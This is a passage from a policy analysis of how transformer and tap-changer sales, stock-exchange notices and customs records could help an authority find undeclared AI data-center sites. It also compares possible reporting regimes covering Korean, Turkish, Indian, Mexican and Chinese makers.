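Reinhausen and Hitachi Energy together have about 65% of revenue, so u is 0.65. The table uses the earlier guesses of 0.9 for a and 0.8 for b, and an assumed m of 0.3 if the supplier knows only the factory or 0.8 if it also has to record the site.

| Coverage of transformer makers | Makers' reports only | With tap-changer reports naming the factory | With tap-changer reports naming the site |
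|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 56% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 45% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 34% | 54% |

Tap-changer reports add more as coverage falls, so the case for monitoring parts suppliers gets stronger as independent makers take more of the market. The values of m are guesses, and 0.65 may be too high for u. Given Huaming's share, Reinhausen and Hitachi Energy supply at most 42.7% of units below 500 kV. If u is 0.427, reports that name the site would add 22 percentage points in the bottom row instead of 33.

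None of the other parts would work as well. Reports on bushings would have a lower m because the same model fits many transformers, and reports on core steel would have an m close to zero.

### Evasive buyers and Chinese parts

An evasive buyer could ask for a Huaming tap changer. A transformer maker outside the regime might refuse a suspicious customer, but a parts supplier would rarely know that an order was suspicious. One capable supplier outside the regime is therefore enough for the buyer to get the part without it being reported. China also has plenty of core steel and makes bushings and pressboard, so a Chinese maker could probably build the whole transformer without buying anything from a company that reports.

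Western governments have limited influence over Huaming. Only 19.9% of its revenue came from abroad in 2025, although overseas sales had grown by about 32% a year since 2023. Huaming cites collaborations with the incumbents Siemens, Hitachi and General Electric in its CWIEME Berlin exhibitor profile, *Shanghai Huaming Power Equipment Co., Ltd*. Even a transformer from an incumbent may therefore contain a Chinese tap changer.

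China has many transformer makers, but Huaming sells four-fifths of the tap changers there. If China joined the regime, the authority could use Huaming's records to find out which factories were building large transformers for Chinese sites, then ask those factories for the sites' addresses.

A maker could also stockpile parts such as tap changers by ordering them as spares for another project, then design the new transformers around them. If a tap changer costs 5% as much as a 300 MVA transformer, the low end of the range in *Industry Overview*, five would cost $2.3–2.6 million at recent European transformer prices. This takes planning, but a government building a secret site could easily afford it.

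### Checking makers and setting conditions of sale

Tap-changer records would also help an authority check whether transformer makers report honestly. If a maker bought 40 large tap changers in a year and reported 30 large transformers, the authority could ask about the other ten. Some may be spares, and some transformers use three single-phase tap changers, so the numbers wouldn't match exactly. But a maker that left out an order would also have to explain where its tap changer went. The same records would indicate how many large transformers are built by makers outside the regime, which would help intelligence agencies decide which makers to watch.

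Hitachi Energy sells parts to its competitors, so it could provide such records even under a regime limited to the incumbents. But those competitors would object to a rival compiling a list of their projects for the authority. Reinhausen doesn't make large power transformers, so its customers would have less to fear from it. One agreement with the company or the German government would cover half of the market by revenue.

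Germany could go further and let Reinhausen sell large tap changers only to makers that say where the transformer will be installed. Exporters of sensitive goods already collect similar statements from their customers. The rule would cover makers in Turkey, India and Korea that no Western authority could order to report. Some would switch to Huaming. *Industry Overview* says that utilities and transformer makers are already adding second suppliers for security. Switching would take time, because a new supplier normally starts with pilot units and wins larger orders only after its products perform well in service.

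## What stock-exchange notices and customs records already show

A transformer maker that no reporting regime covers may still have to publish some of its orders. Stock exchanges require listed companies to tell investors about large contracts, and exporters declare their goods to customs. Some newer makers are easier to observe this way than the incumbents. Astor of Turkey announced four American orders between June and October 2026, while GE Vernova, whose data center business is much larger, mainly publishes totals.

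Investors read stock-exchange notices to learn how much money a contract will bring in and when, and customs officers use import and export records to check the type, value and origin of goods. An authority looking for AI sites needs to know the final buyer and the address, which a company can often leave out of both kinds of record without breaking any rule.

### Announcement rules in Turkey

Turkey's capital markets regulator, SPK, applies a general disclosure test instead of a minimum contract size. SPK's *Özel Durumlar Tebliği* (2014) defines inside information as anything not yet public that could affect a security's price or an investor's decision. A company must publish such information when it arises or when the company learns of it. According to SPK's *Borsa Şirketlerinin Yükümlülükleri*, the duty applies to companies whose securities trade on the exchange, which file their notices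 on KAP, a public website.

Astor's notices suggest how large an order has to be before the company discloses it. In September 2026 it announced the contracts with two American companies for $33,781,500, which it put at 4.7% of its 2025 revenue (Arel 2026, *ASTOR’dan ABD’ye 33,8 milyon dolarlık trafo sözleşmesi*). This implies revenue of about $720 million. The notice left out the customers' names, how the money was split between them, and the number and ratings of the transformers.

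A Turkish company may delay publishing information to protect its legitimate interests if the delay doesn't mislead investors and the company can keep the information secret. The board, or someone it has authorized, must approve the delay in writing. Once the reasons for the delay no longer apply, the company must publish the information and explain why it waited. A leak also ends the delay. If the press reports the information first, the company must respond publicly without waiting for the regulator to ask. A journalist who reported a secret transformer order could therefore force a listed Turkish maker to address it.

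Since October 1, 2026, all companies listed in Turkey have had to publish these notices in English at the same time as in Turkish, according to SPK's *Kurul Karar Organı’nın 13/08/2026 tarih ve 49/1489 sayılı Kararı Uyarınca Yapılan Duyuru* (2026). The rule previously covered only one group of companies.

### Announcement rules in Korea and India

On the Korea Exchange's main market, a company has long had to announce any single supply contract worth at least 5% of its previous year's revenue, or 2.5% if its assets exceed 2 trillion won. HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung are both large enough for the lower threshold to apply. Hyosung's revenue in 2025 was about 6 trillion won, so it has to announce contracts worth about 150 billion won ($110 million) or more.

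Korean companies can also announce smaller contracts voluntarily. They can ask the exchange to let them hold back trade secrets, such as the customer's name, normally until a stated date. The exchange doesn't check that a notice is true. According to the Korea Exchange's guide for its smaller KOSDAQ market, exchange staff only suggest corrections to the wording, and the company is legally responsible for the content.

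India's rules set the lowest thresholds of the three countries. An event counts as material if its value exceeds the lowest of three amounts: 2% of turnover, 2% of net worth, or 5% of the average profit or loss over three years. The company should then disclose the customer's name and the order's nature, approximate value and completion time. Some companies withhold the name, citing a confidentiality agreement. The rule on orders refers to those outside the normal course of business, so a transformer maker could argue that it need not announce ordinary orders, but Indian makers routinely do.

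Indo Tech shows how low the Indian threshold can be. It made a net profit of Rs 25.7 crore in the quarter to June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Indo-Tech bags Rs 166-cr order from AP TRANSCO* (2026). If its annual profit averaged four times that over three years, the 5% threshold would be about Rs 5 crore, or half a million dollars. In September the company announced an order for 26 transformers worth Rs 165.55 crore, an average of Rs 6.4 crore each, so a single transformer could exceed the threshold.

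That notice was also unusually complete. It named the buyer, a state transmission company in Andhra Pradesh, and listed 17 units of 80 MVA at 220/33 kV and nine of 80 MVA at 132/33 kV, for delivery between October 2026 and June 2027. An authority could calculate the exact total capacity, 2,080 MVA, but couldn't tell which substations would get the transformers or whether any would serve a data center.

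### Why large companies announce fewer orders

American rules require a company to announce a material agreement only if it falls outside the ordinary course of business. Selling transformers is GE Vernova's ordinary business, and no single campus order would matter much to its investors. The five main transformers for a gigawatt campus would cost $45–53 million at recent European prices, little more than 0.1% of the company's 2025 revenue of about $38 billion.

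The Korean rule wouldn't change much if it applied to GE Vernova. The company would only have to announce contracts worth at least 2.5% of its revenue, or $950 million, which would pay for the main transformers of about 18 to 21 campuses. The table compares GE Vernova with the newer makers.

| Maker | Basis for the threshold | Approximate threshold | Would it announce one campus's main transformers? |
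|---|---|---|---|
| CG Power | At most 2% of turnover | At most $27 million | Probably |
| Astor | Its smallest recent announcements | $34 million or less | Probably |
| HD Hyundai Electric | 2.5% of revenue | $75 million | Only voluntarily |
| Hyosung | 2.5% of revenue | $110 million | Only voluntarily |
| GE Vernova | 2.5% of revenue, if the Korean rule applied | $950 million | No |

The two Korean makers are thus too large for the rule to cover an ordinary campus order, unless American prices are well above European ones or the buyer orders for several sites at once. The threshold also rises with revenue. If Hyosung's revenue doubled, its threshold would be about 300 billion won.

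Some subsidiaries of incumbent manufacturers have their own stock-exchange listings, which can make their factories' orders public. GE Vernova's Indian company is listed, so its planned sale to an American data center became public through a shareholder vote. Prolec GE has no listing of its own, so a similar order in Monterrey might never be reported separately. Public disclosure therefore depends more on the size of the listed company than on whether the maker is new.

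### Hyosung's September 2026 order

On September 15, 2026, Hyosung announced that two large American technology companies, which it didn't name, had ordered 386.5 billion won of transformers. Lee (2026), in *Hyosung Heavy Industries secures $277 mil. in US Big Tech orders*, reports that the equipment is for new AI data centers in the northern and southern United States. The companies ordered 220 billion won of 765 kV transformers and 166.5 billion won of 345 kV ones.

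Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) gives a total $10 million higher than Lee's for the same contracts. The exchange rate explains the difference, since Lee's figure implies about 1,395 won to the dollar and Evertiq's about 1,347. Anyone compiling such notices would need to match them by contract value in the original currency to avoid counting an order twice.

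Neither account gives the number of transformers, their MVA ratings or the delivery dates. At the European prices of $30,000–35,000 per MVA, the orders would total 8 to 9.6 GVA, enough for five or six gigawatt campuses, but this is probably much too high because those prices are for units of 50–100 MVA, and 765 kV transformers need far more insulation. The total may also include some power twice, if a site steps down from 765 to 345 kV and then again to medium voltage. At double the price, the 345 kV transformers alone would still total about 1.7 to 2.1 GVA, enough for one gigawatt campus.

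The voltage is the best clue to the locations. The United States has few 765 kV lines, and most of them are in the Midwest and Appalachia. Texas approved its first in 2025, so a search would also have to cover planned routes. Still, an analyst with a map of those lines, recent satellite images and the utilities' filings could probably narrow the candidates for the 765 kV site to a manageable number.

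It is less clear which site uses which voltage. Lee mentions the northern site first and 홍 the southern one, so their wording doesn't help match the regions to the two contracts. Each buyer may also have ordered both kinds of transformer.

Hyosung does name some of its customers. When it announced a long-term agreement at the start of July, it identified the grid company AusNet, the state of Victoria and an expected value of about 310 billion won over five years, according to 고 (2026), in *조현준, 호주 전력망 뚫었다···3100억 전력기기 효성 독점 공급*. A utility with a regional monopoly has little reason to hide an equipment purchase, but a technology company may not want its competitors to know where it is building.

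The company's internal records must be much more detailed than its announcement. In early September it set up a data center team that combines its specialists in transformers, circuit breakers, batteries and voltage-stabilizing equipment. 홍 reports that customers increasingly ask Hyosung and HD Hyundai for stabilizing equipment along with transformers. To design such a package, a maker has to know how the site's power consumption will vary. That information, which a transformer order alone would not reveal, could help distinguish an AI campus from a steelworks.

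### Astor's October 2026 order

Astor announced its $90 million American order in early October 2026, probably on October 2. Dünya's *ASTOR ASTOR ENERJİ A.Ş. Yeni İş İlişkisi* lists an Astor notice from that day headed "new business relationship". According to Haberler, the buyer had paid $5 million in advance, less than 6% of the total.

The earlier estimate for this order, based on European prices, was about 2,600 to 3,000 MVA. That would be 11 to 13 transformers at the top rating of 228 MVA, or 26 to 30 at the lowest, 100 MVA. This total is best treated as a rough upper figure because American buyers may pay more per MVA. At twice the price, the order would be 1,300 to 1,500 MVA, about enough for one gigawatt campus.

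Prices vary so much between countries that an order's value is an unreliable measure of the transformer capacity ordered. Indo Tech's order from Andhra Pradesh cost about $8,500 per MVA, roughly a quarter of the European price. At that price, Astor's order would come to more than 10,000 MVA. An American customer surely paid much more per MVA than an Indian utility, but an authority that knew only the value of an order could easily misjudge the size of the site.

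Hyosung and Astor left out different things:

| | Hyosung, September 2026 | Astor, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 386.5 billion won | $90 million |
| Transformer size | 765 and 345 kV, without MVA ratings | 100 to 228 MVA, without voltages |
| Delivery | Not given | In batches during 2027 |
| Location | Northern and southern United States | United States |
| Buyer | Two unnamed technology companies | Not named |
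| Purpose | New AI data centers | Not given |

Hyosung's announcement is more useful for finding AI sites, mainly because it gives the purpose. Astor's order might be for solar farms or an ordinary utility, and an authority would have to ask the company. But the authority would know from the notice which company to ask, roughly when to ask, and roughly how much equipment to ask about.

Several notices together also show how a maker's American business is growing. Astor had announced a $72 million order from another unnamed buyer in June, according to Bloomberg HT's *Astor Enerji, ABD merkezli şirketten 72 milyon dolarlık sipariş aldı* (2026). With the $90 million order and the two smaller ones announced in September and October, the orders total $229 million in under five months, nearly a third of Astor's 2025 revenue. An authority deciding which makers to approach could compile this list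 without anyone's permission.

### Trade statistics

Customs statistics cover unlisted makers as well as listed ones, but in most countries the public sees only totals. The international customs category for transformers above 10 MVA has no upper limit, but countries can subdivide it. American import statistics list units above 100 MVA separately and give their number, country of origin and customs district of arrival. A few expensive transformers from Turkey arriving in one district would be noticeable, although the district need not be near the site where they are installed.

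Korea's monthly totals are harder to use because they mix transformer sizes and don't separate companies. HD Hyundai doesn't publish its own monthly figure, according to 홍. Totals by city would help somewhat, because HD Hyundai, Hyosung and LS Electric build their large transformers in different cities, but even exact totals for each company wouldn't identify the buyers.

A campus's transformers could also be hard to distinguish from normal monthly variation in exports. Korea exported $278 million of these transformers in September 2026, about $31 million (12.7%) more than in August. The main transformers for a gigawatt campus would cost more than that increase at European prices, but a maker would probably ship them over several months. The average price fell by 15.8% from August, implying that volume rose by about a third. An analyst couldn't tell from these figures whether Korea had shipped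 one unusual order or more small units.

### Records of individual shipments

The United States makes public many records of individual sea shipments, taken from ships' cargo manifests, and companies sell searchable databases of them. A typical record gives the shipper, the recipient, the ports, the weight and a description of the goods. Records of this kind linked Chinese transformers to xAI.

A large transformer should be easy to pick out by its weight. The main body of a 300 MVA unit can weigh well over 100 tonnes even without its oil. A search for single packages above 100 tonnes would exclude nearly all distribution transformers and spare parts.

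The recipient's name is less reliable. Importers and foreign shippers can ask American customs to keep their names out of the public data. The listed recipient may also be a freight company. CG's contract for the Tallgrass order, for example, is with the buyer's logistics company, so the manifest might not name the data center's owner. American customs officials have fuller records, including the names withheld from the public, and could share them with an authority if the law allowed it.

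Public manifest data also leave out goods that arrive by truck or rail. Transformers from Korea, Turkey and India have to cross an ocean to reach an American site, but Prolec GE can send its own overland from Monterrey. This is another way the newer exporters are easier to observe than an incumbent.

Peru and Colombia publish fairly detailed import declarations, while Korea and the European Union publish only totals. In 2022 India made it an offense to publish the details of individual companies' imports and exports without legal authority, although commercial databases still offer such records. An authority monitoring a data center in the Middle East or Africa might have only the exporting country's totals unless a government agreed to share its records.

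Shipment records become available much later than stock-exchange notices. Astor's notice appeared months before the first delivery, and HD Hyundai's framework contract runs until 2028. By the time a transformer reaches a port, satellite images may already show the site it is going to. The records would then be more useful for linking a visible site to its owner than for early warning.

### Sales that neither source covers

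A privately owned maker has no shareholders on an exchange to inform. If Virginia Transformer, which is private, builds a unit in the United States for an American data center campus, that unit appears in neither stock-exchange notices nor customs records. The campus might still be found through a utility filing or a building permit.

Domestic sales never pass through customs, so any transformers that Hyosung builds in Memphis for its technology customers will be missing from trade data. Customs records would also help little in China, where domestic makers can supply nearly everything a large site needs.

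Buyers can also split their orders. A developer could order separately for each phase of a campus, often simply because data centers tend to be built in phases, or buy two transformers from one manufacturer and three from another. Split orders can avoid disclosure more easily under fixed thresholds like Korea's than under Turkey's general test, which a manufacturer should apply to related orders together if their combined value would matter to investors. But the manufacturer makes that judgment itself, and it may not know that two project companies have the same owner.

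To estimate roughly what the notices could add, suppose the incumbents report and have 30% of capable capacity, while listed makers outside the regime have another 40%. The earlier guesses were that 90% of undeclared sites buy large enough transformers and 80% of reports lead to the right site. On those figures, the incumbents' reports would find about 22% of the sites whose buyers use one maker and aren't evasive. If half of the listed makers' campus orders led to a public notice, and 30% of those notices led to the site, the notices would add 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 5 percentage points. Full reports from the same makers would add 29.

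Monitoring new announcements would add almost nothing against evasive buyers, who would presumably avoid makers that announce large orders or keep each order small enough to escape notice. Old announcements, like old sales records, are more promising. Exchanges keep them for years, so an authority could start by searching the archives for large transformer orders with no known site.

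## Which makers would fall outside a reporting regime

No law appears to require transformer makers to report what they sell to AI sites. The European Union requires operators of data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, but places no such duty on their transformer suppliers. Notices to investors usually leave out the buyer and the address. The makers left outside a reporting regime would therefore depend on the kind of regime that governments or companies set up. Chinese makers, which have about 60% of the world's transformer capacity, would be outside any regime China doesn't join.

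### The American order of August 2026

An executive order that President Trump signed on August 26, 2026 is the closest American law comes to a reporting rule. The government first numbered it 14420 and later 14421, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), bans the purchase, import, transfer or installation of certain foreign-made grid equipment. The ban applies only if the Secretary of Energy determines that the supplier has ties to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption or other harm to national security.

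A Covered Foreign Entity is a country under an American arms embargo, or any person or company that such a country's government owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 and notes that most supply little to the power industry, so in practice the order is mainly about China. The order's wording appears to cover a Chinese company's factory in India, because of the owner, and an American or Japanese company's factory in China, because of the location.

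The law firm Steptoe advises companies to check where components come from, whatever the country of final production. A Korean transformer with a Chinese tap changer could therefore need the department's attention. Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* lists the treatment of transformers assembled in the United States as an unresolved question.

It is also unclear whether the order applies to data centers' own substations. It covers substation transformers and transmission lines of 69 kV and above, which includes the voltages at which large campuses connect, but its definition refers to facilities needed to operate the transmission network. A substation that a utility builds for a campus, as in Louisiana, almost certainly qualifies, while one that the developer owns might not. SolarQuarter (2026) reported in September that the government had not yet clarified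 how the order applies to data center loads.

The order does not require makers to report sales, but the Energy Department could probably add that requirement. The order gives the secretary all the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including the power to require records and reports on the transactions the act covers. The department could ask importers to declare each Chinese-linked transformer and its destination. It has until about December 24, 2026, to publish its rules. According to McGuireWoods, it has asked companies for ideas on tracing supply chains and on data standards.

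Officials must also recommend ways to identify, inventory and monitor risky equipment that is already in place. The inventory could be valuable to an AI authority because it would come from the buyers of Chinese transformers, whose makers are the least likely to report. However, the emergency concerns grid security, so using the inventory to search for AI sites might need separate legal authority.

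### Three possible regimes

In the simplest regime, companies in allied countries would voluntarily agree to tell a common body about every large transformer they sell, including those made in their foreign factories. "Allied" here means a member of NATO or a country with its own defense treaty with the United States. This includes Germany, Japan, Korea and Turkey, but not India, Mexico or Brazil. Companies could start without a new law, but any of them could leave if an important customer objected.

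Exporting states could instead agree on a licensing list. Each government would require a license to export transformers above a certain rating, make the exporter name the final user and site, and share these records with the other governments. If the United States, Canada, Japan, Korea, Turkey, India, Mexico and the European makers' home countries took part but China did not, the list would bind many more companies than a voluntary agreement would. It would still miss every transformer that stays in the country where it was built, unless members also required domestic reporting.

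A treaty that included China would require each government to collect reports on domestic and export sales from every maker on its territory. International inspectors could check a sample of the records. Such a treaty would cover the most makers but be by far the hardest to negotiate.

All three would need a rule for groups of smaller units. With a threshold of 100 MVA per transformer, none would have recorded the four 84 MVA units proposed for Edsall. A threshold on the total capacity ordered for one site would cover those units, but only if the maker knew the orders were for the same site.

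### Four tests for being outside

An authority can get a maker's records in four ways:

- Owner: a member government has jurisdiction over the parent company, and can order it to hand over its subsidiaries' records.
- Plant: a member government has jurisdiction over the factory, whoever owns it.
- Sale: the transformer enters a member country, which can require the importer or the buyer to declare it.
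- Leverage: members have no legal power over the maker but can withhold parts or access to their markets.

A maker falls outside the regime for a particular order if all four fail, so the same company can be inside for one order and outside for another. If Astor ships a transformer to Texas, American customs can record the buyer even if Turkey belongs to no regime. If Astor ships one to Egypt, an American authority has to rely on leverage, which is weak because Astor does most of its business outside the United States.

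The table applies the tests from the position of the United States and its allies. The sales column shows which of a maker's sales those governments could observe from the buyer's side.

| Maker | Government over the owner | Government over the plant | Sales visible from the buyer's side | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents in the US and Europe | US, Germany, Japan | US and European states | Most | Strong |
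| GE Vernova's Prolec GE in Mexico | US | Mexico | Exports to the US | Strong |
| WEG in Mexico | Brazil | Mexico | Exports to the US | Moderate, through its Missouri plant |
| Korean independent makers | Korea | Korea, US | Sales in Korea, the US and Europe | Strong for HD Hyundai and Hyosung |
| Turkish independent makers | Turkey | Turkey | Sales in Turkey, the US and Europe | Weak until Astor builds an American plant |
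| Indian independent makers | India | India | Exports to the US and Europe | Weak |
| Incumbents in China | US, Germany, Japan | China | Exports to the US and Europe | Moderate |
| TBEA in India | China | India | Exports to the US and Europe | Weak, though India's is strong |
| Chinese makers in China | China | China | Exports to the US and Europe | Weak |

A reporting regime would not reach Chinese makers in China through their owners or plants, and would reach only some of their exports through sales. Whether it covered TBEA's Indian factory and India's independent makers would depend on the Indian government. Makers in Mexico are easier to cover, because Prolec GE would already be included through its owner, GE Vernova, and WEG sells to American buyers whom the United States can question.

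The tests give different results for a voluntary agreement and a licensing list:

| Maker | Voluntary reporting by allied companies | Licensing list without China |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents in the US and Europe | Inside | Exports only |
| Prolec GE in Mexico | Inside | Exports only |
| WEG in Mexico | Outside | Exports only |
| Korean independent makers | Probably inside | Exports only |
| Turkish independent makers | Uncertain | Exports only |
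| Indian independent makers | Outside | Exports only |
| Incumbents in China | Inside, unless China forbids it | Outside |
| TBEA in India | Outside | Exports only |
| Chinese makers in China | Outside | Outside |

A treaty would bring in every maker in the table, as long as the country with the factory signed it.

The entry "exports only" leaves out transformers that are both made and sold in the United States. A transformer that goes from Hyosung's Memphis plant to an Ohio campus needs no export license, so a licensing list would show less about American sites as Korean makers produce more in the United States. Congress could solve this by passing a rule on domestic sales, without consulting anybody abroad.

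### Wassenaar and the supply-chain groups

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Korea, Turkey, India and Mexico are members, as are the home countries of the three incumbents, but China and Brazil are not. The membership looks much like the licensing list described above.

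The United States has also led newer groups on supply chains. One is the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework's Supply Chain Agreement, in force since February 2024. Another is Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025.

| Country | Wassenaar Arrangement | Indo-Pacific Supply Chain Agreement | Pax Silica, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Since 1996 | Yes | Yes |
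| Turkey | Since 1996 | No | No |
| India | Since 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | Since 2012 | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree to control only the goods on its lists, which don't include ordinary power transformers. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and none of the rules apply to domestic sales. Members could add large transformers to the lists, but every change needs consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block it.

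Transformers would also fit poorly with Wassenaar's criteria. A dual-use item is supposed to be a key element of military capability, and members are meant to consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement. A 345 kV transformer can supply a hospital district as well as an AI campus, and makers in China, which is not a member, sell many of them. Members could still control transformers under their national laws, as governments sometimes do when the group can't agree on an item.

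The supply-chain groups are an even weaker basis for reporting. Their members exchange information about shortages and coordinate investment, but neither group requires private companies to disclose their customers. Korea and India belong to both, so their officials can at least discuss transformer reporting with the United States there, but Turkey and Mexico would need another forum.

### The scale of Chinese manufacturing

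Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Chinese companies have 60% of global transformer capacity. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) gives the same share for output. Both figures include small transformers, and they may come from one original estimate. If the share were the same for large units, a regime without China could cover at most 40% of world capacity for them.

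China's transformer exports rose 36% in 2025 to a record 64.6 billion yuan ($8.9 billion), according to Pan. In March, Caixin Global (2026) reported a lower total of $7.7 billion and a faster rise of more than 45%, probably because it counted a different set of products. The average exported unit cost about $28,200, which implies around 315,000 units. One 300 MVA transformer costs more than 300 times as much at recent European prices, so nearly all of the exported units must have been small. China's share of world exports above 10 MVA, which was a quarter in 2023, is a better guide to its exports of large transformers.

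The United States took 6.3% of China's power equipment exports in 2025, down from 8.3% in 2023, according to Caixin Global's March figures. It was still the largest market, but Saudi Arabia's share had risen from 1.3% to 5.3% over the same period. Exports to the United States were worth about $2.4 billion across all kinds of power equipment. An American threat to close the market would therefore put only a small part of the Chinese industry's exports at risk, and exports are only part of its sales.

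*US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) cites a much larger estimate, from Wood Mackenzie, that the August order could affect more than $22 billion of imports recorded since the start of 2025, almost all of them Chinese. Most of this can't be transformers, since China sold only $8–9 billion of those to the whole world in 2025. The order also covers grid batteries and inverters, which probably account for much of the difference.

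### Chinese transformers in the United States

Caixin Global's April report notes that Chinese makers face barriers in the most demanding markets, including certification, politics and gaps in technology. Some have overcome them. In 2025 the Chinese maker JSHP delivered a 765 kV transformer to Ohio one year after the order, according to T&D World's *JSHP* (2026), a trade-show listing based on the company's own information. Rystad's account, summarized by Power Peak Digest, refers to 765 kV "units" with the same lead time, but the listing mentions only the one in Ohio. A single delivery shows that JSHP can build for the highest American voltage, but it is weak evidence that every buyer would get a transformer in a year.

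JSHP's output figures are easier to believe because they are consistent with each other. The company ships two or three transformers and reactors a day, for voltages of 110 to 800 kV, and has delivered more than 15,000 of them. Over the listing's two decades, that averages about 750 a year, or two a day. Hitachi Energy delivers a little over 1,000 power transformers a year. JSHP's count includes reactors and probably many modest 110 kV units, so the two companies aren't equal in capacity. Even so, one Chinese company with a 100-acre site operates on a scale not far from an incumbent's.

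Another Chinese maker, Yawei, has built almost exactly what a gigawatt campus needs. In November 2025 it finished a 250 MVA, 345 kV transformer for an American power company and shipped it, according to the Nantong government's *China's first fully insulated UHV transformer rolls off the line in Hai'an* (2025). The customer had ordered three after a tender earlier that year, so Yawei completed the first in under a year. Together the three could carry about 710 MW with no spare. The sale suggests that American utilities have not avoided Chinese transformers entirely.

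Four weeks after Trump signed the order, the Chinese company Sanxing Medical Electric announced that a subsidiary had won a $132 million contract to supply oil-filled transformers for the battery system of an American data center, according to Yicai Global's *China's Sanxing Hits Limit-Up on Bagging USD132 Million Equipment Deal* (2026). The contract equals 6.1% of the company's 2025 revenue. Sanxing withheld the buyer's name, the ratings and the delivery dates. Its transformers mostly serve distribution networks and industry, so these are probably small units rather than a campus's main transformers. The parties may have begun the deal before August 26, in which case the ban would not apply.

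If the Energy Department blocks Chinese transformers for data centers, the effect on monitoring will be mixed. American developers will have to buy from Korean, Mexican, Indian or domestic makers, some of which might report, and this would raise coverage of sites in the United States. But a Chinese company that can't sell there has no reason to cooperate with an American authority, and it will look for more customers in places such as Saudi Arabia, where the authority has the least information. The order allows the secretary to exempt approved vendors, so the department could keep some leverage by making disclosure a condition of approval. That condition would probably have to serve the security of the grid.

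Foreign governments cannot use any of the four means of getting a maker's records when the site is in China. A Chinese developer can buy a Chinese transformer made with Chinese parts, and only the Chinese government can require the maker to report the sale. A treaty with China would therefore add more coverage than recruiting all the independent makers in Korea, Turkey and India.

### The TBEA factory in India

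Since before the transformer shortage, India has required bidders for public contracts from countries that share a land border with it, including China, to register with a government committee. In 2026 the finance ministry waived this requirement for four Indian subsidiaries of Chinese companies, for two years from June 24, according to *Exemption from procurement guidelines granted to four Chinese electrical equipment manufacturers* (Pillai, 2026). The four are TBEA Energy India, Nanjing Electric India, New Northeast Electric India and Taikai Electric (India), and each has a factory in the country. Between them they make extra-high-voltage transformers, switchgear and glass insulators, and TBEA matters most for AI sites because it makes transformers.

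The companies can now bid for contracts from central government agencies, above all Power Grid Corporation. India's junior power minister, Shripad Naik, told parliament in July that they must meet requirements for domestic content, testing and cybersecurity, according to the Press Trust of India's *Four firms with ownership from neighbouring nations to bid for power project* (2026). Naik justified the waiver by citing the need for competition, stable prices and more supply. India needs about 120 GVA of new substation capacity every year until 2032, according to Industrial Info Resources' *India's Transformer Companies Eye Transmission Push Despite Chinese Presence* (2026). The same article describes Indian makers as unworried by the newcomers.

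The registration rule applies only to public buyers, so a private data center developer in India never needed the waiver. The change matters more for the public substations that supply a campus.

Whether a reporting regime would cover TBEA's Indian factory depends on whether it applies by ownership or by location. A voluntary agreement among allied companies would leave the factory out because its parent is Chinese. If India joined a licensing list, the list would cover the factory's exports but not its domestic sales. If India also required reports on domestic sales, the factory would have to provide them on the same terms as CG Power or Siemens Energy. India could get the contracts, drawings and test reports held at the factory without Beijing's help. Files at the head office would be harder to obtain, because a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign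 law enforcement without approval.

India also has leverage, because the waiver ends in June 2028 and the government could make reporting a condition of renewing it. TBEA would have to choose between disclosing its Indian sales and losing access to India's largest buyer of transmission equipment.

This would cover only TBEA's factory in India, not the rest of the company. A developer in the Gulf who wanted five 400 kV transformers could ask TBEA to build them in China instead, leaving no record in India. Covering the Indian factory would therefore do little to catch a buyer trying to avoid reporting.

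The incumbents' factories in China could also fall outside a reporting regime. Hitachi Energy is spending $300 million to expand there, according to Caixin's *全球最大变压器制造商日立能源投资3亿美元在华扩产* (2026). Hitachi Energy's Japanese parent could promise to report sales from all its factories, but the Chinese ones might need Beijing's permission to send the records abroad. The authority running the regime should therefore ask each company which of its factories local law prevents from reporting. Otherwise it might mistake missing reports from China for an absence of sales.

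### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group handled new exporters

The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that members may export only if the buyer accepts safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

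As more countries learned to make nuclear equipment, the Nuclear Suppliers Group invited them to join. Argentina, South Korea and South Africa joined in the mid-1990s, Brazil in 1996, Turkey in 2000 and China in 2004. The group now has 48 members and encourages other governments to follow its guidelines. Members tell each other when they refuse to sell certain items, and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. This makes it harder for a buyer to go from one supplier to the next until one agrees.

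The Nuclear Suppliers Group's record with new exporters is mixed. After joining, China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older deal covered them. Other members disputed this but didn't stop the project. Pakistan stayed outside the group, and the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had centrifuge parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member either. The Malaysian company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A transformer factory that sells through a broker could more plausibly be unaware that it was supplying an AI campus, because high-voltage transformers have many ordinary uses.

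The lesson for transformers from the Nuclear Suppliers Group is to bring in new exporters early and to share refusals or suspicious inquiries. A maker that turned down an anonymous buyer for five 345 kV units could alert other makers. Turkey, Korea and Mexico already belong to the group, so their governments know how such a system works. India is not a member, but the group gave it an exemption in 2008, and its government has agreed to follow the guidelines.

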